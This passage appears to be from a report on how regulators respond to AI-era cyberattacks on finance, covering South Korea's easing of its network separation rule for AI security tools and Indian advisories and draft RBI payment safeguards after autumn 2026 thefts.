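### South Korea's network separation rule

South Korea's network separation rule requires financial firms to keep their internal networks separate from the internet, which leaves an intruder fewer ways to reach critical systems. Regulators introduced it in 2013, after a cyberattack paralysed several banks and broadcasters. But the rule can also cut banks off from useful defences, because the strongest AI models run on their developers' computers and banks normally reach them over the internet. Financial firms say the rule makes it harder for them to detect and counter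 attacks, according to *Fighting AI with AI* (Park, 2026).

The Financial Services Commission began with temporary exceptions. In June it was preparing to let ten firms use AI for security, according to 이데일리's *금융위, 신한·하나·우리·카뱅 등 10개사 망분리 완화…AI 활용 허용* (2026). 도's *금융권 AI 보안 문턱 낮춘다…망분리 완화 대상 75곳으로 확대* (2026) reports that in the first trial, AI could analyse millions of lines of code within hours, and its results did not depend on the skill of the staff using it. This supports using AI to find flaws in a bank's software, but it doesn't show that AI would catch an intruder.

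In September the commission opened a second round to 75 firms, with places for 15. It planned to choose them provisionally on 7 October, but a month later the selection had not begun. A lawmaker told a parliamentary hearing that only 20 of 49 eligible firms had applied for an exception, as reported in 도 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 이억원 금융위원장 "AI 공격은 AI로 막아야"⋯망분리 완화 추진*. Firms were reluctant to pay for new systems because the exceptions lasted one year and could not be renewed. The lawmaker also proposed a shared AI defence for savings banks, which average about six security staff each.

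The autumn breaches gave both sides new arguments, because the rule had not kept the attacker out of the banks' outer systems but may have helped protect the core ones. On 4 October the commission's chair, Lee Eog-weon, called for fighting AI with AI. Two days later 박 and 조 (2026), in *AI는 AI로 맞선다더니… 무더기 해킹사고에 망분리 속도조절 [AI 해킹 후폭풍]*, criticised the authorities for inconsistency, because they were now slowing their plans to relax the rule.

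By 3 November, 37 firms had reported 40 security incidents since the first breach came to light. Park puts the total damage at more than 473,000 records exposed and at least 1 billion won (about $737,000) stolen. These figures do not separate attacks that used AI from the rest.

On 5 November, Lee announced that the commission would phase out the rule and replace it with a security framework based on AI. A task force is due to produce a plan by the end of March 2027, and firms that can manage the risks best may move first. According to 도, the commission repeated on 1 December that it would lift the rule only for firms with advanced security, and said it would widen the exceptions for testing new technology.

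Hwang would rather keep systems separated to different degrees, depending on their importance, because every new connection gives hackers another opportunity. A bank might let an outside model examine its public website while keeping its payment systems offline. Banks could also run open-weight models inside their own networks, which would avoid the internet connection but leave their defensive AI some months behind the best.

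### Guidance to Indian firms

Indian authorities are asking firms to improve both their general security and their payment checks. CERT-In's advisory of 20 November tells firms to review their business applications, important records, user accounts and connections to other companies, and asks them to plan for automated break-ins when they set up monitoring. The advice applies to firms "irrespective of the sector in which they operate", according to IANS's *CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors* (2026). Earlier that month, I4C and CERT-In had recommended stronger security and closer monitoring of transactions, Free Press Journal reported.

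On 27 April, the RBI, India's central bank, sent banks an advisory on AI-accelerated attacks, and it issued another for non-bank payment operators, according to KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI accelerated cyber threats and related safeguards* (2026). This advice came before the thefts that autumn and did not prevent every loss, but the thefts do not show whether the victims had followed it.

Banks are also putting pressure on the smaller firms that use their payment systems. Business Standard's *Banks push fintechs to plug fraud risks amid surge in digital payments* (2026) reports that banks are tightening checks on payouts and on the merchants that fintechs accept as customers. A small lender may find its bank's demands harder to ignore than an advisory, because it cannot pay out loans without the bank.

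Draft RBI rules would also require banks to offer customers a one-tap "Stop Switch", limits that customers set themselves and a check by a trusted person, all from July 2027, according to MK's *RBI draft*. Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) reports that the RBI has dropped an earlier plan for a compulsory one-hour delay. These measures could help a customer whom a fraudster is pressing to make a payment, but they would do little for a lender like Spandana or Niyogin, because the thieves took those companies' own money.
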